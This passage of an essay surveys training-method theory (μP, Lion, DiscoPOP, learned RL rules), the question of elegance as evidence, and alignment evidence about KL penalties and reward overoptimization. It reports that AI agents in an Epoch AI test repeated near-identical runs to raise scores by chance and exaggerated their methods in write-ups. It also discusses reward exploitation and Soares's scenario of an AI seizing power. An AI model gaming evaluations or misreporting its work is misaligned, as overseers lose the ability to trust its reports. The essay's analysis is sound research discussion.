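Theorists have also made progress on eligibility traces, running records of recently visited states that let one reward update the value estimates of many states. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) provides a general tool for proving that off-policy methods with traces are stable. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which came 17 years after TDC, proves that TDC with traces converges without the projection step that earlier proofs had to add. Gradient TD is now a plausible choice for deep reinforcement learning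 but is still rare there.

### A quantitative prediction: μP

Trying many learning rates on a large model takes too much compute, and the best rate for a narrow network is often too high for a wide one. μP (maximal update parameterization), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed, predicts how the rate should change with width.

In a layer with 100 inputs, each either 1 or −1, random initial weights of about 0.1 in size give an output of about 0.1 × √100 = 1, because the products of weights and inputs partly cancel. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. The gradient depends on the inputs, so these changes line up with them, and their effects on the output add together instead of canceling. With a learning rate of 0.001, the output changes by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

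| Inputs | Size of initial weights | Learning rate | Initial output | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.1 |

The wider layer starts with smaller weights so that its output is still about 1. With the old learning rate, one step would change that output ten times as much. To keep the change the same, the learning rate has to shrink by the same factor as the width grows.

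*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested whether settings tuned on a small model would also work on a large one. With settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights, BERT-large, which has 350 million, beat its published results, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights, the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 also beat its published results, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The published results are an uneven baseline, because the original developers may have tuned less well. But the experiments showed that settings tuned on a model more than a hundred times smaller than the target can be competitive.

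Developers adopted μP quickly. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models trained with variants of μP, and cites signs that Grok-2 used μP and that Llama 4 used something similar.

Several groups had noticed that under μP, learning rates carry over well to wider networks only with a particular form of weight decay. Kosson and colleagues then examined why. AdamW normally shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the decay strength, so when μP lowers η for a wide network, the decay weakens too. "Independent" weight decay raises λ to compensate.

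The difference matters because updates grow the weights and decay shrinks them until the two effects balance. From then on, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). If a network becomes 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. Relative updates then become four times smaller with standard decay, as μP prescribes, but stay the same with independent decay, which cancels μP's adjustment. Yet when Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models of up to a billion weights, learning rates carried over well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay, even though standard decay followed μP throughout training.

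They traced the failure to the assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. This was true at the start of training, but the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width.

One cause is batch size. Each update combines many examples, and the other examples in a batch each have a weak effect on any one example's output, but these effects add up. They dominate when the batch is much larger than the width, as in these runs, which used about a million tokens per batch and at most 6,144 inputs to a layer. The other likely cause is that weight decay erases the random initial weights. The weights then consist mostly of recent updates and line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do, so wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights, which independent decay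 provides.

On this account, μP's remaining benefit is that it makes the first updates in a wide network smaller. Warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it, has a similar effect. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing μP's scaling and changing the warmup instead. A longer linear warmup didn't help enough. An additional warmup that rose exponentially worked nearly as well as μP, though it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Image classifiers didn't need the extra warmup.

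μP therefore works partly for a different reason from the one in its derivation. Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent decay a valid and practical method. Its derivation was also useful in a way that TRPO's bound was not. It made a definite prediction about quantities that researchers could measure, so they were able to find out when it stopped being true and what took over. Their experiments covered only AdamW, and they expect that optimizers such as Muon could behave quite differently.

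### Methods found by search

The program search that produced Lion tried out candidate optimizers on small tasks. Lion keeps a running average *m* of past gradients and updates each weight by

new weight = (1 − αλ) × old weight − α × sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

It then replaces *m* with 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*, where *g* is the current gradient. Apart from decay, every weight moves by exactly α. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it keeps only one running average.

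Programs that do best on small tasks often do less well on large ones, so Lion's developers also tested the leading candidates on larger tasks and simplified the winner. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that Lion transferred well to image models, was similar to or better than Adam on language, and went into production in Google's system for predicting clicks on search ads. It also identifies cases where the gains were small or not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues later found that well-tuned optimizers of this type had only a modest advantage over AdamW in language-model training. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) argues that transfer depends on how well the search tasks match the scale and gradient statistics of real training. Because Lion's rule is only a few lines long, researchers could analyze it and work out what problem it solves.

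DiscoPOP came from a different kind of search. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked a language model to propose new preference losses, trained models with them, and reported the scores back to it. The best loss blends DPO's with an exponential one. If *x* is the quantity βh from DPO's loss, which measures how far training has favored the preferred answer, then

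loss = (1 − *s*) × ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) + *s* × e⁻ˣ, where *s* = σ(*x*/0.05)

The loss is 0.79 at *x* = −0.1, 0.85 at 0, 0.87 at 0.1 and 0.61 at 0.5. Training starts at *x* = 0, where the loss rises with *x*. The first updates therefore push slightly toward the rejected answer, and it seems unlikely that anyone would derive a loss that does this.

Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP transferred to tasks that the search hadn't used. But the search used a single β of 0.05, and the loss had difficulty converging when β was much smaller or larger. Methods found by search typically have this weakness, because the search selects only for performance under the conditions it tries. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include DiscoPOP among the eight losses they tuned, so it is also unclear whether it would beat a well-tuned DPO. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) built transfer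 into the design by searching for a loss on simulated robots and then using it on language models.

### Search inside a safe family

Automated search can also be combined with theory. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* searched only among mirror learning algorithms, a family whose updates Kuba and colleagues had proved never make the policy worse. These algorithms differ mainly in the drift, their penalty for changing the policy. The search represented the drift as a small neural network, trained policies with many variations of this network, and shifted it toward the variations that produced the best final policies.

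*Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains how the network's design ensures that every candidate meets the theorem's conditions on the drift. The network has no constant terms, and every input contains a factor that is zero when the new and old policies agree.

The researchers then studied the learned drift and wrote a formula that imitates it. For an action with a positive advantage *A* whose importance ratio *r* has risen above 1, the formula is

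drift = (*r* − 1)*A* − 2 tanh((*r* − 1)*A*/2)

With *A* = 2 and *r* = 1.5, clipping has already stopped PPO from pushing the action's probability up, while this rule still pushes it up with 79% of the initial strength. Both the learned drift and the formula performed well on simulated robot tasks, including ones the search hadn't used. As with PPO, the theorem can't explain the good performance, but it narrowed the search to a simple function with a clear role, which people could then read and simplify.

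Oh, Farquhar and colleagues removed most of this structure in DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Their agents made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. A second network set the targets for those predictions and for the policy, and the search adjusted this network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward. Some of the predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards and changes in how random the policy was.

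Disco57, the version discovered on 57 Atari games, beat existing methods on those games. It also outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on the survival game Crafter. Neither was used in the search, so these results show more about transfer than the Atari scores do. A version discovered on 103 environments did better still. This is the best evidence so far that search can produce a general learning rule, although the games have much in common. Because the rule is a neural network rather than a formula, analyzing it or deriving guarantees for it is much harder than for Lion.

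### Can language models invent training methods?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a human-designed method from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

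*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, SDPO, not on a theorem but on the observation that a language model can often identify its mistakes once it has read an error message or a correct solution. In SDPO, the model answers a question, then reassesses each token of its answer with this feedback added to the prompt. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward the ones it makes with it.

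They then derived the gradient of this loss and found that it is a policy gradient with the advantage

ln(probability of the token with feedback / probability without it)

If feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, that token's advantage is −2.3, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get 0. GRPO would give every token in the wrong answer the same negative advantage. The derivation also made SDPO easy to add to existing code, since only the advantages change. Two further changes came from practice and made training more stable. One averages the teacher over time or keeps it close to the initial model, and the other replaces the KL divergence with a symmetric measure.

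SDPO solved 48.8% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved GRPO. In science and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful answers, SDPO beat a tuned GRPO on seven of ten combinations of model and task after five hours of training. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use the feedback, and its gains were larger for larger models. A follow-up, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), uses SDPO for wrong answers and GRPO for correct ones.

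Neither AI model came close to this improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and it achieved only 15% when training time was equal. Its method also appeared to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated how new and effective their methods were.

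The company Prime Intellect also tested agents without internet access and got a similar result. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

The models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These results come from one training method and a few runs, and Owen and Bye stress that the models are improving very quickly.

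## Is mathematical elegance evidence that a method will work?

Elegance can be a good reason to try a training method, but it is weak evidence that the method will last. Researchers often have to choose which ideas to develop before they can test them properly, and many are drawn to elegant ones. They praise derivations that are simple, make few assumptions, reveal a symmetry or unify several known methods under one principle. Physicists and philosophers have long argued about whether such qualities indicate that a theory is true. The record in physics is mixed, and only part of the argument applies to training methods.

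### Dirac's and Weinberg's trust in beauty

Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, made the best-known case for beauty in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963). He drew on a story he had heard from Erwin Schrödinger, whose first wave equation for the electron included relativity but disagreed with measurements of the hydrogen atom. Schrödinger dropped the work for some months, then published a rougher version that left out relativity and fitted the data. The disagreement turned out to come from the electron's spin, which was then unknown. Dirac concluded that it was "more important to have beauty in one's equations than to have them fit experiment", because the mismatch may come from a minor detail.

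Dirac also treated beauty as a reason to believe a finished theory. If an experiment had contradicted general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, Dirac would have blamed some secondary assumption. The philosopher James McAllister defends this reasoning in *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories*. An experiment usually tests a theory together with the extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction, and if the prediction fails, the experiment doesn't show which of them is wrong.

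The same problem arises with training methods. When an optimizer with a good derivation loses to Adam, the cause may be the method itself, a badly chosen learning rate, or networks designed with Adam in mind. But machine learning researchers can often test the other explanations directly, for example by retuning the learning rate, so they have less need to rely on elegance when deciding what to blame.

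The Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg took a view similar to Dirac's. The Salvo magazine article *A Beautiful Science* quotes him as saying that a sense of beauty has guided physicists even in judging whether finished theories are valid. But Weinberg (1998) also warned that physicists can revere a theory such as general relativity so much that they become unable to reassess it.

Dirac's taste was not always reliable. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, gives infinite answers unless physicists remove the infinities by a procedure called renormalization. When Freeman Dyson asked Dirac about the theory in 1950, he replied that the new ideas might have seemed correct "if they had not been so ugly", according to Fu in *Beauty Leads to Truth*. Yet Dirac acknowledged in 1963 that the theory agreed with experiment to many significant figures. According to *Which fine-tuning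 arguments are fine?* (2009), Dirac's pursuit of beauty led him into scientifically sterile work many times.

### The aesthetic induction

McAllister has also tried to explain where scientists' sense of beauty comes from. *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (McAllister, 1989) separates two sets of standards for judging theories. Consistency, accurate predictions and breadth follow from the aim of science and don't change. Simplicity, symmetry, the use of familiar models and agreement with the philosophy of the day are matters of taste that scientists learn from experience. Scientists come to value the features of a successful theory and expect other theories with those features to succeed too, but the preference fades when such theories fail. McAllister calls this process the aesthetic induction in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996).

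As a result, taste lags behind evidence. Astronomers had long worked with circles, so many found Copernicus's circular orbits beautiful and Kepler's ellipses ugly, although the ellipses were right. People still disagree about which astronomy was the elegant one. Andrew Gelman's *When does the quest for beauty lead science astray?* (2018) contrasted the pleasing systems of Copernicus and Kepler with endless epicycles, the small circles that earlier astronomers added to larger ones. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that people had held on to epicycles because they thought circles were beautiful.

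A similar lag may help explain why, as LeCun complained, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years. If they had come to see convex losses and convergence proofs as marks of good work, a method without them would have looked unpromising even when it performed well.

McAllister sees little evidence that scientists have yet found an aesthetic feature that reliably goes with success. He still defends the induction, arguing that if such a feature exists, scientists will eventually find it this way, and if none exists, no other approach would do better. Fu objects that scientists can lose by this strategy, because a taste unconnected to the truth can mislead them in the meantime. That seems right, and the danger is greatest when evidence is scarce, which is also when people rely most on taste.

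Fu thinks one aesthetic feature, consistency, is evidence of truth, since a theory that contradicts itself can't be true. Weinberg, for example, gave up on a modified quantum mechanics because it would have allowed instantaneous signals, which special relativity forbids. But a training method isn't true or false. Adam still works even though its convergence proof was wrong, so an error in a derivation can discredit the explanation of a method without showing that the method fails.

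Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, gives simplicity a more basic role. Every successful theory has endless rivals that fit the same data, such as the theory that gravity obeys Newton's law until midnight tonight and a different law afterward. Scientists reject these rivals without testing them. Maxwell argues that in doing so they assume nature is unified, and that science would collapse without some such assumption. Without a modest version of it, no number of successful training runs would be a reason to expect the next one to succeed. But that version rules out only absurd alternatives, so it doesn't help anyone choose between Adam and Shampoo, since both apply one short rule throughout training.

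### Did beauty mislead physics?

Hossenfelder's book *Lost in Math* (2018) argues that the pursuit of beauty has led fundamental physics astray. One of its main criticisms is of naturalness, the expectation that the basic numbers in a theory, once expressed without units, should be neither very large nor very small. Two huge numbers that almost cancel also count as unnatural. The most discussed case is the mass of the Higgs boson. Butterfield's review of the book, *Lost in Math?* (2019), explains that this mass is the difference between two numbers that match in their first fourteen digits. Many physicists hoped to explain the match by supersymmetry, a theory with extra particles that would make the cancellation automatic. When Butterfield wrote, the Large Hadron Collider had found none of these particles, even at energies where physicists had hoped to see them.

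Hossenfelder (2018) objects in *Screams for Explanation* that a near-cancellation is improbable only relative to a probability distribution over the possible values. Nobody can measure that distribution with only one universe to observe. Hossenfelder counts one successful prediction from naturalness, the charm quark, and at least three failures, including the Higgs mass. Physicists often cite two more successes, but in both cases they recognized the naturalness problem only after experiments had found the particle that solved it.

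Butterfield accepts much of the book's criticism but thinks it makes physicists sound more naive than they are. In his view, they treat beauty as a fallible guide shaped by past successes. He adds that supersymmetry may help physicists understand their existing theories better even if the particles don't exist. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends a version of naturalness based on the autonomy of scales, roughly the idea that large-scale physics shouldn't depend sensitively on small-scale details. If that is the real basis of naturalness, its failures are evidence against an assumption about physics and provide little evidence about beauty.

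Butterfield also retells Weinberg's example of Kepler, who tried to explain the relative sizes of the planets' orbits by fitting regular solids between them. Astronomers now regard those sizes as accidents of the solar system's history. Researchers could easily make the same mistake when they look for an elegant explanation of why an optimizer suits the standard neural network designs, because people chose many features of those designs for convenience.

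Gelman's own cases come from statistics, which is closer to machine learning. Statisticians used to favor certain priors, or starting assumptions about an unknown quantity, because they were mathematically simple and seemed natural. They later realized that these priors contained very strong information. Gelman and a colleague also spent a long time looking for the right formula for a model's effective number of parameters, which they needed to estimate how well the model would predict new data. They eventually decided that no such formula existed, and measured the predictions directly by leaving out part of the data and predicting it from the rest.

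### Reasons to pursue and reasons to believe

Many of these disputes become easier once we separate deciding what to work on from deciding what to believe. Benjamin Bloem-Reddy (2021), in *Beauty in Machine Learning*, applies this distinction from the philosophy of science, which calls the first a logic of pursuit and the second a logic of justification. Beauty may help a researcher develop a new theory, but it shouldn't be the main justification for the theory, particularly when large groups go on working on it.

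Machine learning has some kinds of elegance that researchers can measure. Statistical learning theory provides bounds of the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + complexity of the model

so when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one has the better guarantee. Symmetry can make a model simpler. Suppose a layer turns a 100-by-100 image into another of the same size. If it treats every pair of positions separately, it needs 100 million weights. If it applies the same 3-by-3 filter everywhere, it needs 9. When objects look the same wherever they appear in the image, the second layer can do the same job with far less complexity.

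These results concern the trained model, however, and there is no comparable theorem that an optimizer with a simpler derivation trains networks better. The bound also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bloem-Reddy points out that developers often deploy a system without testing it under the conditions it will meet. Physicists can usually test a theory before it affects anyone, but a machine learning system may get its first real test after it has already affected people.

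An elegant idea with a modest chance of success can be worth trying on a small network, because the trial takes little compute. A company's largest training run is far more expensive, so using the method there requires much stronger evidence. Differences in taste are also useful when researchers choose what to pursue. Bloem-Reddy, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, argues that these differences spread the risk because researchers who value different things explore different ideas.

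### How far should a derivation change the odds?

Bayes' theorem can show how much a derivation should change someone's estimate of whether a method will last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new training methods last, and that 80% of the lasting methods and 60% of the failures have a derivation. Some methods also come with a risky prediction, one that would probably be wrong if the theory behind it were wrong. Suppose such a prediction comes true for 50% of the lasting methods and 5% of the failures.

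| What we know about a method | Lasting methods | Failures | Chance that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It has a derivation | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| It has no derivation | 20 | 360 | 5% |
| Its risky prediction came true | 50 | 45 | 53% |

A derivation raises the chance that a method will last only from 10% to 13%, because most failed methods have one too. A successful prediction raises it from 10% to 53%, because such predictions are ten times as common among lasting methods as among failures. μP made such a prediction about how the best learning rate changes with a network's width. These predictions usually require some theory, so the 53% already includes most of what the derivation contributes.

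The result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of failed methods had derivations. If only 20% did, a derivation would raise the chance of success to 31%. The true figure is hard to find because researchers seldom publish their failures. IPO and gradient temporal-difference learning have derivations and never became standard, but people remember them partly because of those derivations, so we can't estimate the rate from such cases.

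This is also a practical problem for the aesthetic induction. Someone who learns the field from its famous successes sees that 80% of them have a derivation and may conclude that derivations matter a great deal. To correct that impression, they would need to know how often methods with derivations fail.

### Derivations that come afterward

In the example, people look for a derivation while a method is still new. A derivation found after the method becomes popular usually deserves less weight, because theorists then have a reason to look for one and can keep looking until they succeed. If they would eventually succeed for almost any popular method, we learn little from the derivation about why this particular method works.

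Theorists who already know which method works can also choose assumptions that lead to it. For instance, the argument that derives Muon from a limit on the size of each step leads to gradient descent or a simplified Adam if size is measured differently. A method's success is already a reason to expect more success, and a theory built to fit that success adds no new data, so treating the theory as further evidence risks counting the same evidence twice.

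On the other side, the logical connection between a set of assumptions and an update rule is the same whenever someone writes it down, so it would be odd if the argument's strength depended on its date. Old evidence has also supported theories in physics. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newtonian predictions when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference. Physicists still count this as strong support because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get the right answer.

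The discount should depend on how much freedom the theorist had in choosing assumptions. The derivation's date helps indicate this, because theorists can't adjust their assumptions to fit a result that doesn't exist yet. But a late derivation with few arbitrary choices may still deserve nearly full weight. Theorists can also strengthen a late derivation by using it to predict something new, such as which part of the method engineers could remove without harming it.

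### Can people judge research before testing it?

Elegance is useful as evidence only if people can tell a good derivation from an impressive-looking one. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) tested this in *The nonsense math effect* with 200 people with postgraduate degrees. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had picked one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there.

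| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Experience reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Most machine learning researchers would belong to the first group in the table, which showed no clear effect, although the spread of the ratings is consistent with a true advantage of up to about 3 points. The task was also easier than reviewing a machine learning paper, where unnecessary mathematics usually looks relevant and can take hours to check. Eriksson's participants, most of whom had master's degrees, earned 50 cents for about five minutes'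 work, so they had little reason to read as carefully as a reviewer should.

Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without connecting them tightly. Steinhardt cites one of his own papers, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the proposed algorithm but might have made the paper seem deeper. Mathiness can also make ad hoc methods seem better justified than they are. People often defend heuristics by citing the no free lunch theorem, which states roughly that no learning method is best on average over all possible problems. As Lipton and Steinhardt note, the theorem doesn't rule out methods with guarantees. Two critics picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

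Even experts who understand an idea may misjudge how it will turn out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives detailed figures for the 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, each of which took about 100 hours to carry out.

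| Average score for effectiveness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before the experiments were run and slightly lower afterward, though the final difference could be due to chance. The average rating for human ideas stayed stable, but reviewers may still have misjudged individual ideas, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Until the experiments were done, reviewers often had to speculate about the results. The study didn't measure elegance, but elegance is one of the few qualities that reviewers can assess before an experiment is run.

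## Can alignment researchers rely on the same evidence?

Alignment researchers can rely on this evidence only in part. Developers can usually see from the loss curve that an optimizer is bad, and they can switch back to Adam. But an alignment method can pass every test its developers run and still fail later, when the model becomes more capable or gets opportunities it never had in testing. Adoption and good results under equal tuning are weaker evidence for an alignment method because they reflect only what developers can already observe. Knowing why a method works matters more, since that is the main guide to when it will stop working.

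### The first critical try

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, argues for theory in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He imagines a country that tests a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but that is weak evidence of what he will do with an army. Researchers in a laboratory likewise observe an AI only while it can't seize power. Soares argues that only a theory of how the AI thinks could connect its behavior in the laboratory to its behavior once it can seize power. Without such a theory, he adds, regulators couldn't tell real solutions from fake ones.

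The same essay contains a strong argument against relying on such a theory. New theories of complicated systems often fail the first time people use them in a new setting. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but an engineer who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would fail. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit. Soares thinks humanity should stop building more powerful AI and look for another route rather than trust theory, partly because he expects a better understanding of AI to make it more capable before it makes it safer.

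Other researchers put more trust in experiments. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work directly on safety problems, measuring progress by empirical feedback. A commenter on Soares's essay makes a similar point about the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data with gliders. However, Soares is worried about a case with no second attempt, whereas the brothers could build another glider after a crash.

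The disagreement is largely about how closely dangerous failures will resemble smaller ones that researchers can study first. If the resemblance is close, experiments should catch most of the dangerous failures. Otherwise, researchers need a theory that they can't fully test. The KL penalty in RLHF shows how much theory and experiment can each establish, because researchers have derived it, proved theorems about its limits and measured its effects.

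### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Without a KL penalty, the best policy under RLHF always gives the highest-scoring answer to each question. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. In practice, it makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent.

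With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is the one from which DPO's derivation starts:

best policy ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the earlier example, the reference policy favored answer B by ten to one and the reward favored A by a factor of 2.7, so B remained 3.7 times as likely as A. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. Training adjusts the network to minimize its KL divergence from this updated distribution, which makes it a form of variational inference.

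Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. To stop a model from cursing, for example, developers could define the target as the reference policy with all answers that contain curse words removed. They could then train a model toward that target, or discard those answers and sample again.

The derivation explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Developers also count on the penalty to protect against errors in the reward model, which the derivation doesn't address because it takes the reward as given. If the reward model overrates flattery, the Bayesian update makes the model more flattering. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit such errors and that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

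### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring the damage from reward errors directly would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimization.

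They fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves are

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses invented constants, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2.

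| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which here corresponds to about 1,400 sampled answers. Sampling more makes the chosen answer worse on average, though its proxy reward is higher.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. By the reasoning in the earlier Bayesian example, a successful prediction like this is much better evidence than a derivation.

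In their experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it worked no better than stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that early stopping also implicitly limits KL divergence, as do PPO's limits on each update, though the Bayesian result doesn't formally cover either. The experiment therefore counts against the explicit penalty more than against staying close to the reference policy in general.

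KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement, so developers can't set a safe KL limit for one and apply it to the other.

Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, like the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

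### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can protect against reward errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

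Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy could imitate the reference policy nearly all the time and occasionally pick an answer with an enormous error.

| Size of error | Probability under reference policy | Probability under new policy | Average reward gained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | At least 10 | 0.15 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.01% | At least 100 | 0.003 |

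The policy in the second row gains ten times as much reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about fifty times smaller. If this pattern continues, the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Utility then returns to the reference policy's level, provided that utility itself isn't heavy-tailed. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that gave answers with errors over 1,000 just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

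The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Capping the reward rules them out but can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty makes utility grow without limit. The factor exp(reward/β) then splits into one factor for utility and another for error, so the policy favors useful answers just as it would if the errors didn't exist.

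To find out which case applies, they examined the scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though no search can cover all possible text.

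But if the tails are light, the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because error and utility aren't independent, so whatever produces a large error may also make the answer worse. They point out that even a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality isn't enough to prevent this.

For example, suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the proxy is exact for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the middling answers in between. About one answer in a billion has quality above 6, while about one middling answer in 800 scores above 6. Selecting answers that score above 6 therefore yields almost only middling ones.

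The theorem about heavy tails doesn't require independence, but the reassuring one does, and independence seems to fail in practice. This is a general problem with using proofs as safety evidence, because a proof that a safeguard works applies only if every assumption holds, whereas one plausible case is enough to show that it can fail.

### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

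gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

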